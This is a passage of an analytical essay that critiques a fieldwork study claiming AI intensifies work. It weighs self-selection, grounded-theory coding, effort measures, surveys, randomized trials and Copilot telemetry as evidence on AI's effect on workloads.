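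One test of whether extra work is voluntary is whether a person could return to her old pace without being penalized. If the designer stops coding in October and her manager asks why the prototypes are late, coding had become part of her job, even though nobody ever assigned it. One developer in the survey by Feng and colleagues wrote that AI was not required and that "work requirements and deliverables are unchanged". These are separate conditions, and Ranganathan and Ye report only that AI use was optional. Evidence on whether requirements changed could include deadlines from before and after AI, or an account of someone who slowed down. Ye may well have collected some over eight months, but she has not published it.

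The same survey suggests that not being ordered to use AI only partly protects developers from burnout. Feng and colleagues combined workload and pressure to use AI into one measure of job demands. Developers who scored one standard deviation higher on it scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on burnout, and workload contributed more to this than pressure did. Developers with more autonomy and better resources for learning AI reported less burnout. The researchers surveyed people only once, so exhausted developers may just have judged the same workload more harshly. One of the four burnout questions was also about whether the workload was manageable, so part of the link between job demands and burnout comes from measuring workload twice.

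### Self-selection

Optional use also creates a problem, because people who choose a tool may already differ from those who don't. Suppose a company has 200 employees, half of them keen workers who work 50 hours a week and half who work 40. The company buys an AI subscription for anyone who wants one. 80 of the keen workers and 20 of the others start using AI, and nobody's hours change.

| | Keen workers, 50 hours | Other workers, 40 hours | Average week |
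|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 80 people | 20 people | 48 hours |
| Don't use AI | 20 people | 80 people | 42 hours |

A researcher who arrives after the tools are introduced finds that AI users work six hours longer than everyone else. The figures are correct, but AI caused none of the difference. The same 100 users already averaged 48 hours before they had the tools, which a baseline would have shown.

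A baseline for users alone is not always enough to show whether AI lengthened their hours. Suppose a product launch adds three hours to everyone's week just as the AI subscriptions arrive. Users go from 48 hours to 51, and a researcher who followed only them would attribute the extra hours to AI. Non-users go from 42 to 45, which shows that something else caused the increase.

Ranganathan and Ye have not published a measured baseline or a comparison with non-users, and their article does not describe any employee who did not use AI. They never claim that users worked longer than non-users, but self-selection could still affect their conclusions. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to be interviewed by Ye, and AI may have lengthened only their workdays. In that case the article would describe the enthusiasts accurately but mislead a manager about colleagues who would use AI only if told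 to.

METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, had a self-selection problem in an experiment that began in August 2025. It paid 57 software developers to work on tasks of their own choosing and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

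METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 4% among newly recruited developers, but considered this probably too low because the most enthusiastic users and the most suitable tasks were missing. If enthusiasts were overrepresented in Ye's interviews, the bias there would be in the opposite direction. METR's difficulty also suggests that a comparison group would have been hard to find, since a programmer at a technology company who avoided AI by late 2025 was probably unusual in other ways too.

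### What people's own comparisons can repair

Ye's interviews deal with the simplest form of this problem. She asked people how their own work had changed, so each person was compared with themselves, and permanent differences between people don't affect that comparison. A keen worker in the invented company would have told her, if he remembered correctly, that he worked 50 hours both before and after AI.

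A before-and-after comparison still includes the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. After the hypothetical product launch, every AI user could truthfully say their week had grown longer since AI arrived. People may also turn to AI because they are already busy. An engineer whose teammate quits in June might take over their projects and start using a coding agent in the same week. He would be busier after adopting AI, but mostly because his teammate quit. Randomly assigning the AI licenses would address both problems.

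Ye could ask for reasons in the interviews, which a table of hours would not provide. The engineer might mention the resignation himself. If a designer says she began coding because the AI could correct her mistakes, that is fairly good evidence of a cause, since a product launch does not teach anyone to program. The lack of a comparison group therefore weakens the finding about task expansion less than the others. It weakens the finding about longer days much more, because almost anything that happens at a company can keep people late.

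### A company that required AI

Other employers have rewarded or required AI use. Meta made AI use a formal part of evaluations in 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*. But Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, dropped AI use from its reviews about a year after announcing that they would include it, as Munis (2026) reported in *‘I’m not going to force you’*.

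*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented mandate to use AI, at a medical-device company in China. The study ran from March to December 2025, almost exactly the months of Ye's fieldwork. The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees on 1 March, but only 14.8% had tried it by the end of the month. The chief executive's office then required each of them to make at least 200 queries a month. Employees received a warning the first time they fell short and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay if they did so repeatedly.

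By the end of June, only 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once, despite the threat of a fine. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31% were either exact repeats or unrelated to work. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month, as people rushed to fill their quota.

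In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100, but branches told their staff at different times, and 15 branches kept the old target through December. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per person per month, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. That gain is surprisingly large for one or two fewer queries a day, and the sales figures cover only eight branches, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

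These results support the view that optional use matters, because a mandate can create work of its own. Even enthusiasts, who had tried the assistant before the mandate, sent fewer repeated or off-task queries once the quota fell. An observer who visited in the last week of a month would have seen people prompting constantly and might have mistaken this for the blurred boundaries that Ranganathan and Ye describe, when much of it served only to fill the quota.

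The two companies had different rules on AI use, but they also used AI for different work. The Chinese company's assistant mostly helped people find and summarize internal information, while some employees at Ye's company ran agents and wrote code. Gong and colleagues also counted queries, not working hours or tasks taken over from coworkers, so their results cannot show whether a mandate would increase or reduce task expansion.

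The sense of momentum is probably the finding least likely to carry over to a workplace with an AI-use quota, because employees who repeat a question to meet the quota are unlikely to feel empowered by it. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, told the *Washington Post* that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later feel devalued and look for ways to merely satisfy the requirement, according to the excerpt on Slashdot. Checking other people's AI-assisted work could easily be as much of a burden under a mandate, or more, because reluctant users would produce some of it.

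Expectations might no longer rise slowly, because managers can announce the new pace. One Amazon engineer said she had heard that her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools", according to eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms*.

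## How does the study get from field notes to the claim that AI intensifies work?

Ranganathan and Ye have published their conclusion but not the analysis behind it. Ye's description of the project to Counts fits inductive analysis, in which researchers build an explanation from many observations instead of testing one they chose beforehand. The best-known version is grounded theory, which Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in a 1967 book. Nobody outside the project knows whether the two researchers followed it, but its steps are a useful guide to the work of turning field notes into a claim.

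### From notes to an explanation

In *How to do a grounded theory study*, Sbaraini, Carter and colleagues (2011) describe each step of their study of why some Australian dental practices had taken up a program for preventing tooth decay while others hardly used it.

The team began by coding, or labeling, short passages of the interview transcripts. When dentists explained how they chose new products, the labels stayed close to their own words, such as "Doing my own little research". The team then compared labels across interviews and grouped several of them into a category, "seeking out evidence". Finally, they linked this category to others to explain how dentists make sense of new information. The interviewer also wrote memos, and in one she wondered whether other practices had rejected the program simply because it made no money.

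In grounded theory, researchers start their analysis during the fieldwork so that it can influence whom they talk to next. Sbaraini and colleagues started at the practice where the program had worked best. Everyone there described it as seamless, so they went next to a practice that had barely used it. Dentists there said some patients were "unreliable" and not worth offering preventive care. The team interviewed seven patients whom dentists considered unreliable and ten they considered reliable, and the two groups talked about dental care in very similar ways.

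The last step is to look for cases that do not fit the claim. *Qualitative Research for One Health*, a guide to methods, calls this essential and says that inexperienced investigators often neglect alternative explanations. Sbaraini and colleagues searched for accounts that their theory could not explain, and revised it until it covered all their data. This makes a theory more complete, but does not show that it can predict new cases. At the company Ye studied, the cases to look for would have been people who used AI heavily and still went home early.

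### A product manager writes some code

Ranganathan and Ye report that product managers wrote code with AI and that engineers reviewed and finished some of it. They have not published their field notes, so the following note is invented. A product manager uses AI to write a feature that lets customers download a report. He submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the company's code, but it only half works. An engineer walks over, spends twenty minutes explaining the problem, and later finishes the feature herself.

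A researcher might label the parts of this note "trying code with AI", "submitting unfinished work", "coaching at a desk" and "finishing a colleague's code". She would then compare it with notes about designers who wrote code and researchers who took on engineering tasks. "Trying code with AI" would go in a category like task expansion, and the engineer's coaching and repairs in another. She might link the categories by proposing that AI gives people enough knowledge to start a task but not always enough to finish it, so somebody else has to. To check this, she would look for product managers whose code needed no repairs.

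The choice of labels strongly affects the conclusion. "Finishing a colleague's code" could just as well have been labeled "getting a head start from a colleague", because the field note would be the same whether AI had saved the engineer time or added to her work. Suppose she spends two hours on coaching and repairs. If she would once have spent six hours building the feature from a written request, AI has saved her four hours. If the company would otherwise never have built the feature, AI has added two hours to her work.

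Ye could tell whether a task was extra work by asking what would have happened to it before AI. She apparently asked something similar, because *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* describes people attempting work they would previously have "outsourced, deferred, or avoided entirely". Avoided work is new to the company, outsourced work moves from a contractor to an employee, and deferred work may just get done sooner. The article does not break the work down into these categories.

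Some management researchers use the Gioia methodology, a variant of grounded theory that makes such choices easier to inspect. *Using the Gioia Methodology in International Business and Entrepreneurship Research* explains that they keep the participants' terms separate from their own categories and show readers how they got from one to the other. A member of the team can also act as devil's advocate. In the magazine article, "just trying things" is the employees' phrase and "task expansion" is the researchers'. The article quotes no employee calling the change intensification. A chart connecting the two sets of terms would let readers object to a particular step, but it would not show whether the engineer had saved four hours or lost two hours.

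### What "intensifies" can mean

The economist Green (1999), in *It's Been a Hard Day's Night*, separates extensive effort (the time people spend at work) from intensive effort (how hard they work during that time). Gaps between tasks, when the body or mind can rest, reduce intensive effort. In Britain, average weekly hours fell slightly, from 37.7 in 1983 to 36.8 in 1998, while surveys and other evidence indicated that work was becoming more intense.

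Green also separates effort from performance. In a simplified version of his formula, a worker's output per hour is α × β, where α is what the worker would produce at a normal level of effort that a person can sustain without harming their health, and β is actual effort as a multiple of that norm. Skill raises α, and AI presumably does too, so people can get more done without working harder.

Suppose a designer and an engineer each work 45 hours a week at normal effort, and AI then lets them produce 50% more per hour at that effort. The designer shortens her week but fills every pause with prompts, while the engineer works into the evening at a relaxed pace.

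| | Hours per week | Effort per hour (normal = 1) | Total effort | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of them before AI | 45 | 1.00 | 45 | 45 |
| Designer with AI | 40 | 1.20 | 48 | 72 |
| Engineer with AI | 50 | 0.85 | 42.5 | 64 |

The designer's work has intensified in the ordinary sense, although she goes home earlier. The engineer puts in less effort overall, but his longer week would count as intensification in Ranganathan and Ye's wider sense. Both produce at least 40% more, so someone who saw only their output could easily conclude that both were working harder.

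The claim that employees "worked at a faster pace" could therefore mean more effort or just better tools. The evidence on multitasking and lost breaks is closer to what Green means by intensive effort. It also matches the definition used by the TUC, the British federation of trade unions. That definition includes the rate and difficulty of tasks, whether people do them at the same time, and the gaps between them, but not a wider range of tasks.

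Required and voluntary effort can also move in opposite directions. Green, Felstead and colleagues found in *Work Intensity in Britain* that the share of workers whose jobs required very high speed most or all of the time rose four percentage points to 31% between 2012 and 2017, while discretionary effort, meaning effort beyond what the job requires, declined. If extra effort at the company Ye studied went from optional to expected, that change could account for some of the later pressure, even on people who were doing no more than before.

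### The cycle, link by link

Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle with five links. *Using the Gioia Methodology* points out that researchers can turn the links in such a model into propositions to test.

| Link | What Ranganathan and Ye report | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up tasks | A faster pace, without task times | Tasks take as long as before once checking and repairs are included |
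| Faster tasks raise expectations of speed | Fast work became visible and normal; many people felt more pressure than before AI | Expected turnaround times stay the same, or rise first in teams that barely use AI |
| Higher expectations increase reliance on AI | The claim itself, without an example | People use AI more before they feel any pressure |
| More reliance widens the scope of work | Product managers and designers write code; researchers do engineering tasks | Heavy users of AI stick to their old jobs |
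| Wider scope makes work larger and denser | Engineers repair colleagues' code; people have more tasks open | People drop as many tasks as they add, or save more time than they lose |

The evidence is strongest for the link between reliance on AI and wider scope, because employees could explain that AI filled gaps in their knowledge and gave them immediate feedback. It is weakest for the claim that higher expectations made people rely on AI more, since most of the article's examples involve people who used AI because it was easy or enjoyable. If enjoyment explains most of the increase in use, work may have grown even without pressure from colleagues.

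Ye's own summary of the cycle, which she gave to Counts, leaves out this weak link. She said that greater capability leads to more output and then to higher expectations, which pressure people to expand their work further. In this version, expectations add to the work whether or not people come to depend on AI.

Other research gives some support to the idea that expectations can rise without orders from a manager. Green (1999) found that colleagues were the most notable source of the increased pressure to work hard in Britain between 1986 and 1997. But pressure can also come from elsewhere. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI lengthens the workday more where it makes monitoring more efficient, and where competition leaves workers too little bargaining power to keep the gains. Ye could look for either source by asking people when they first noticed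 that others expected faster work, and who those others were.

Rising expectations also make effort harder to measure. Green assumes that people judge their own effort against a fairly stable social norm. If everyone at the company works 20% harder, an employee may sincerely describe that as a normal day, and interviews would then understate the increase.

The article also does not explain how the last step of the loop, more and denser work, leads back to the first. Overloaded people might plausibly turn to AI for help, but they might also stop experimenting because they have no time.

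Even in a closed loop, the workload may level off. If AI first adds 10% to someone's workload and each round adds half as much as the last, the total increase approaches 20% (10 + 5 + 2.5 + ...). If every round adds another 10%, the workload grows until the person runs out of time or refuses more work. Ranganathan and Ye call the cycle self-reinforcing but publish no figures that would show which pattern it follows.

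### Other explanations

The cause is uncertain partly because employees chose whether to use AI. The company may also have grown, faced tight deadlines or changed its tools in 2025, and the two publications give no details about any of these. Fieldworkers normally date their notes, so Ye's could help show which changes came before the work intensified.

If the company won customers faster than it hired engineers, product managers may have written code because nobody else was free. According to the article, employees absorbed work that might once have justified a new hire. AI may have made hiring unnecessary, or a hiring freeze may have pushed people toward AI. If, for example, product managers were already coding in May and a freeze began in September, the freeze cannot have started the coding, but if the freeze came first, both explanations remain possible.

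Eight months of fieldwork makes it easier to rule out deadlines as the cause of more intense work, because the researchers can check whether the intensity continues after a deadline passes. If people prompted until nine at night before a big release and were still doing so a month later with nothing due, the release would be a poor explanation.

If novelty caused the extra work, the work should fade as employees lose interest in the new tool, whereas the cycle should keep it going. Ranganathan and Ye argue that the excitement fades but the workload stays. An observer at the firm from April to December was well placed to see which happened, at least for employees who started using AI early in that period. It would help a lot to know whether the designers were still coding in December.

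AI tools also improved quickly that year. Anthropic made its coding agent Claude Code generally available in May 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Employees may have attempted more because the tools could do more.

This could add to work without any cycle. Green (2002), in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?*, proposed that some technologies are "effort-biased", meaning that they raise the output of people who work hard more than that of people who don't. Laptops and mobile phones made time away from the office more productive, so taking that time off meant losing more output. An agent that can work through the night similarly increases the output people lose if they go home without giving it a task. Each better tool would then give people more reason to do extra work, even if nobody's expectations changed.

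This explanation casts doubt on the cycle but not on the broader claim, since AI would still be adding to work. Timing could help distinguish the two explanations. A jump in coding just after a new agent arrived would suggest that the tool caused it, while a gradual rise between releases, as employees saw what their colleagues were producing, would fit the cycle better.

Work was also intensifying long before generative AI. Green, Felstead and colleagues (2022), in *Working Still Harder*, found sustained intensification in Britain between 2001 and 2017, and could attribute only 51% of it to causes they could measure. Some employees who felt busier in 2025 than in 2022 might have felt that way without AI. But a slow national trend is a much weaker explanation for a designer starting to code in a particular month.

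The most persuasive field evidence would be the same sequence of events repeated at different times. Suppose three designers get access to an agent in May, July and October, and each begins coding within a few weeks. A product launch in June could not explain all three. Each designer might still have asked for the agent because they had already decided to learn to code, but an interviewer can ask about that.

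### Reported strain and predicted harm

Employees reported the pressure, the juggling and the breaks that no longer refreshed them, but the more serious harms in the article are mostly predictions. Ranganathan and Ye write that a growing workload "can" lead to cognitive fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions, and that early productivity "can" give way to lower-quality work and turnover. They do not report that any employee burned out or resigned because of AI. But in one sentence they write, less carefully, that for workers "the cumulative effect is fatigue, burnout" and a feeling that work is harder to leave, and a reader could easily take that for a result.

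Press coverage presented one of the researchers' warnings as a finding. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *Fortune* that the focus on productivity "could potentially lead to lower-quality work, the researchers found", but the researchers published no measure of quality. Engineers corrected colleagues' AI-assisted code, so some drafts had faults, but if the engineers caught them, the finished software may have been as good as before.

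The predictions are reasonable. Green's 1999 paper, for instance, found that self-reported stress rose along with effort. But it explains why eight months may be too short to tell whether a pace is sustainable. Teachers work intensely during the term and recover in the holidays, while foreign-exchange dealers may keep up an extreme pace for a decade before they burn out.

Turnover would be hard to judge even with the company's records. If 10% of 200 employees normally leave each year, about 13 would leave in eight months, and a rise to 18 could easily be due to chance.

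## What do surveys show that this fieldwork cannot, and the reverse?

Ranganathan and Ye write that "many" employees prompted AI during lunch, which could mean a quarter of the company or nearly everyone. Survey researchers can measure how common a habit like this is, compare groups, and ask again a year later. If their sample is representative, the result also applies beyond the people who answered. But they have to know in advance what to ask, and they depend on people to describe their own work accurately.

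### Who saves time

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults, 20,275 of whom had jobs, conducted between 21 June and 11 August 2026. About 45% of the workers used AI for their job at least once a month, and 33% both used it that often and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

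A survey can compare industries, which fieldwork at one company cannot. In information and technology, the industry closest to the company Ye studied, 74% of workers reported that AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality or service. The claim that AI doesn't reduce work therefore comes from the kind of workplace where people are most likely to say it saves them time.

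A large sample also lets researchers examine why groups differ. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% reported saving an hour or more, compared with 20% of high school graduates. But 74% of the first group used AI at least monthly, compared with 30% of the second. Dividing the share who saved time by the share who used AI gives about 80% and 67% among users, so most of the gap comes from the difference in how many workers use AI.

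In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 66% of workers at workplaces where almost everyone used AI said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Of the survey's results, this one bears most directly on Ranganathan and Ye's cycle. It fits the idea that widespread use raises expectations, but demanding employers may also push more of their staff to use AI. Lazer and colleagues asked people only once, so they cannot tell which came first.

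Lazer and colleagues' question about employer expectations also leaves out pressure from coworkers, which Ranganathan and Ye emphasize. Someone who felt pressure from fast coworkers, but whose manager had not asked for more, could truthfully answer that their employer expected no more than before.

Lazer and colleagues recruited people online, filled quotas for race, age and gender in each state, and weighted the answers to match the US population. This corrects for having too few older people, for example, but not for the possibility that people who fill in online surveys are more at ease with chatbots than their neighbors are. If the 20,275 workers had been a random sample, chance alone would rarely have moved the 33% figure by more than about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 15 points for forty randomly chosen interviewees.

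### Adoption, task by task

The economists Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher measured AI use in more detail for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers for their occupation and showed them its ten most important tasks, according to a US government database. Workers selected the tasks they regularly did, then the ones they used generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers regularly doing it who use generative AI for it.

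The economists call adoption "widespread but shallow." People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it, so two people with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all. Ranganathan and Ye describe no employee who did without AI, which is more noticeable given this result, although adoption was probably higher at a technology company that paid for the subscriptions.

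Survey figures like these differ sharply from those other researchers get by sorting chatbot conversations into tasks. Bick and colleagues compared their results with analyses of conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no two of the four measures had a correlation above 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement). One reason is that software sorts the conversations by their text, usually without information about the user's occupation. A lawyer's request to tidy up a contract may therefore be classified as general editing instead of legal drafting. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the database lists that task.

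A survey of adoption counts each employee once, while a chat log records every prompt, so an employee who sends fifty prompts a day to fix one spreadsheet accounts for a large part of the log.

### What a questionnaire misses

If a product manager at the company Ye studied had taken the survey by Bick and colleagues, she would have seen ten tasks typical of her occupation, probably not including writing code. She might have reported using AI for market research and writing specifications, but the economists would not have learned that she had started to program. Ye could discover this by sitting near her at work. Now that Ye has discovered it, a survey researcher could ask people whether they have recently used AI for a task that used to belong to someone else's job.

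A national survey also samples individuals rather than coworkers. If it included a designer who writes code, it would almost certainly miss the engineer who repairs that code, whereas Ye could talk to both. The designer might report that AI saves her three hours a week without knowing that the engineer spends four hours repairing her code.

People also leave out work they don't think of as work. An employee who used AI during every lunch break could honestly report the same working hours as before. Asking whether she sent any prompts during lunch yesterday would work better than asking how long she worked, but a researcher would have to suspect the habit to ask about it.

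Surveys are also poor at showing the order of events unless researchers survey the same people more than once. Even then, a survey repeated every few months could easily miss a change that took three weeks, such as colleagues getting used to same-day prototypes and then starting to rely on them. An observer who visits twice a week is much more likely to notice it.

### Saving time and still having a full day

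A survey about the work AI creates can still miss the total workload. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners at nine organizations between 28 October 2025 and 10 January 2026, overlapping with the last two months of Ye's fieldwork. Just over half estimated that AI saved them at least four hours a week. But 34% found prompting difficult and time-consuming, and 36% reported excessive rounds of revision that needed more review. One respondent described a cycle of reviewing, prompting again and evaluating that could take more effort than ordinary development.

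Dasanayake and colleagues concluded that AI moves mental work from producing things to checking them. They could not tell whether the total rose or fell, because they had not designed the questionnaire to measure it. A respondent who reported saving four hours may or may not have subtracted the time spent checking. The sample was also about as small as Ye's, and the organizations forwarded the invitation themselves, so the percentages estimate prevalence no better than a count of her interviews would.

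A worked example from METR (2026) shows how AI can save time without shortening the workday. A software engineer works eight hours a day, spending one hour on each of four documents and four pull requests. AI then halves the time she needs for a pull request. She could finish her old work in six hours, but she stays for eight and completes eight pull requests instead of four. In the last row of the table, which extends METR's example, she also completes two more pull requests in the evening.

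| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours worked | Hours the same work would take without AI | Hours "saved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| With AI, old workload | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| With AI, more pull requests | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| With AI, plus an hour in the evening | 4 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 5 |

If the engineer thinks about everything she now gets done, she will report saving four hours a day, even though she works as long as before. Once she starts working in the evening as well, she will report saving five. Reported savings can therefore rise because the workday is longer, and a researcher who asked only about savings would see the increase as good news.

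The extra work may also be worth less than the time it would have taken without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap because people turn to tasks that AI has made quick. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project but would have taken days without AI. Much of the task expansion at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied could be of this kind, though they do not report how useful the added work was.

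To detect both effects, a survey would need several questions:

- How many hours did you work last week, including any prompting in the evening or during breaks?
- How long would a typical week's work from before you had AI take you now?
- Which of last week's tasks would you not have done at all without AI?
- How long did you spend checking or repairing AI output, including your colleagues'?

Answers to the first question distinguish the engineer's eight-hour day from her nine-hour day, and answers to the second show that her old work now takes six hours. Ideally, researchers would ask about hours both before and after people got the tools, and they would still need separate questions about effort.

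### How well people judge their own speed

Better questions will not help much if people misjudge how long their work takes. METR tested this in a randomized trial (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

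The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the slowdown it found no longer describes current tools. In METR's next experiment, which began that August, ten of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 for the same programming task. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of active work as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight.

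Faster tools do not necessarily make people better judges of their own speed. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure. There are hints that people still overestimate their gains from AI. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the survey and the trial involved mostly different people and the survey question was about value rather than speed. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

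METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans toward thinking that its staff had learned to be careful from its earlier results, but they may also have overcorrected, or they may do different work.

If people generally overestimate AI's help, the hours saved in the Northeastern survey are probably too high. The same mistake could make workdays longer. An engineer might take on work that would need ten hours without AI, expecting AI to cut it by 20% so that it fits into an eight-hour day. If the work takes 19% longer instead, she will work nearly twelve hours. She could sincerely tell a survey researcher that AI saves her time and tell Ye that she feels stretched. Nobody has tested whether this happened at the company Ye studied. But her fieldwork began while METR's first trial was still running, so the employees were probably using tools of the same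 generation as those in the trial, at least in the early months.

Working with agents makes it even harder to track time. Some developers in METR's later experiment struggled to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. An employee running three agents at once might give any of several reasonable answers about how long one task took.

### Rating tasks during the workday

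Researchers can rely less on memory by asking people about each task soon after they do it. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, did this with 22 developers at two California offices of the software company SAP. On three ordinary workdays, the developers logged when each task started and ended and whether they had used AI. They also rated their productivity and their cognitive load (how much mental processing the task took). They logged 445 tasks, 120 of them with AI, and rated both productivity and cognitive load higher for the tasks with AI.

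The developers also spent two sessions on short tasks the researchers set. They reported a lower workload when they used either the code suggestions or the chat function of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than when they worked without it, but not when they used both on the same task. The results probably differ from those on ordinary days because the developers then chose when to use AI, and used it mostly for coding and debugging, which are demanding anyway.

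Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, compared only development tasks, some done with AI and some without. Cognitive load was higher with AI, at 4.72 on a seven-point scale versus 4.14 without it. Productivity was 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence that AI makes work mentally denser, and the developers did not have to recall months of work to provide it. But they may have saved AI for their hardest problems, and the researchers had encouraged them to use it for at least an hour a day.

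Before the study, the same developers had tended to agree that AI reduced their mental effort and made work less strenuous, so their general opinion was more favorable than their ratings of individual tasks. Ye's interviewees showed nearly the opposite pattern, sounding more strained when they looked back on their work as a whole. The two patterns can coexist, since a demanding task can be exciting. Three days of ratings also cannot show whether strain builds up over eight months.

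### The 62% burnout figure

Some online posts credit the Berkeley study with survey results it did not produce. *UC Berkeley Study*, a post by a manager of software engineers, gives burnout rates of 62% for associates, 61% for entry-level workers and 38% for top executives "by month six of the study". *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* contains no burnout percentages.

The three figures come from DHR Global's *Workforce Trends Report 2026* (2025), where they appear for the same three groups. DHR Global, an executive-search firm, surveyed 1,500 desk workers, a third each from North America, Europe and Asia. It published the report on 18 November 2025, almost three months before the magazine article.

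The post also gets the meaning of the figures wrong. DHR Global asked whether burnout increased, decreased or did not affect people's engagement with their work, and 62% of associates said it decreased their engagement. Across all respondents, 52% gave that answer. Another 26% said burnout increased their engagement, which is so strange that it suggests some of them misunderstood the question. A much higher share, 83%, felt at least some burnout, and the post also quotes that figure and correctly credits it to DHR Global.

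AI is not among the five leading causes of burnout in DHR Global's report. The share of respondents who blamed an overwhelming workload rose from 35% to 48% in a year, while the share who blamed long hours fell from 58% to 40%. These changes would fit a workday that is getting denser without getting longer, but the respondents worked in many industries, and their answers do not show whether AI contributed.

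A reader could have doubted the post without finding the original survey, because a company of 200 people might have eight top executives, and 38% of eight is about three people.

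## What does telemetry show that this fieldwork cannot, and the reverse?

Telemetry does not depend on memory, and it can cover evenings, home offices and the days when Ye was not at the company. Many programs keep their logs for months or years, so researchers can often look up how people worked before they had AI, which Ye had to ask about. But a raw log only lists actions with timestamps, so somebody has to decide which actions count as work and how long each one lasted.

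### From timestamps to hours

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had to make such decisions about email for *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They grouped emails into sessions. A session starts when a worker opens an email in Outlook and ends when the worker closes an email and opens no other for 15 minutes. An email left open counts for at most 15 minutes.

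The log can record different session times for the same three minutes of reading. Suppose an analyst opens emails at 9:00, 9:12 and 9:26, reads each for one minute and works on a spreadsheet in between. Neither gap reaches 15 minutes, so the log shows one session of 27 minutes. If she opens the third email at 9:30 instead, the log shows two sessions totaling 14 minutes. If she reads all three one after another, starting at 9:00, it shows three minutes.

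The rule for counting time can greatly change a result. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, an earlier report on the same experiment with fewer firms, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) counted only time spent reading emails. Workers in the control group read for 2.8 hours a week, and access to Copilot cut that by 12 minutes. In the later paper, email sessions took up 11.7 hours a week, and access cut them by 77 minutes. Sessions also include time spent writing replies, which Copilot can draft, so some of the larger saving may be real. But Dillon and colleagues found that regular users packed their email into fewer sessions, which lowers session time even if they read and write no faster.

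ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, defines the workday as the time between an employee's first and last activity on a computer (ActivTrak, 2026). This "workday span" includes breaks for things like lunch, a dentist appointment or the school run. Someone who works from nine to five and sends a single prompt at nine in the evening has a span of 12 hours. Two such evenings a week would add 96 minutes to her average span, though the prompts might take only two minutes to type.

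Measures of concentration differ just as much. ActivTrak's "focus time" is time on one task without interruptions, attention shifts or collaboration. Dillon and colleagues define "concentration time" as any stretch of at least 30 minutes during the working day without Outlook activity. By that definition, an hour-long meeting or lunch break counts as concentration if the worker doesn't use Outlook during it.

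### The Copilot experiment

Microsoft ran the experiment with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Copilot was new, and each firm could buy only 300 licenses. The firms recruited 7,137 workers, mostly in early or mid-career jobs such as analyst and project manager, and gave licenses to a randomly chosen half. Random assignment removes the self-selection problem that optional use creates. Firms did not require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks.

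Many workers with a Copilot license hardly used it. The average license holder used it in 41% of weeks, and 10% never opened it. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and the firm a person worked for predicted their use much better than their earlier work habits did.

Dillon and colleagues had telemetry for at least four months before each firm handed out its licenses and for up to 24 weeks afterward. They compared how much each group's habits changed.

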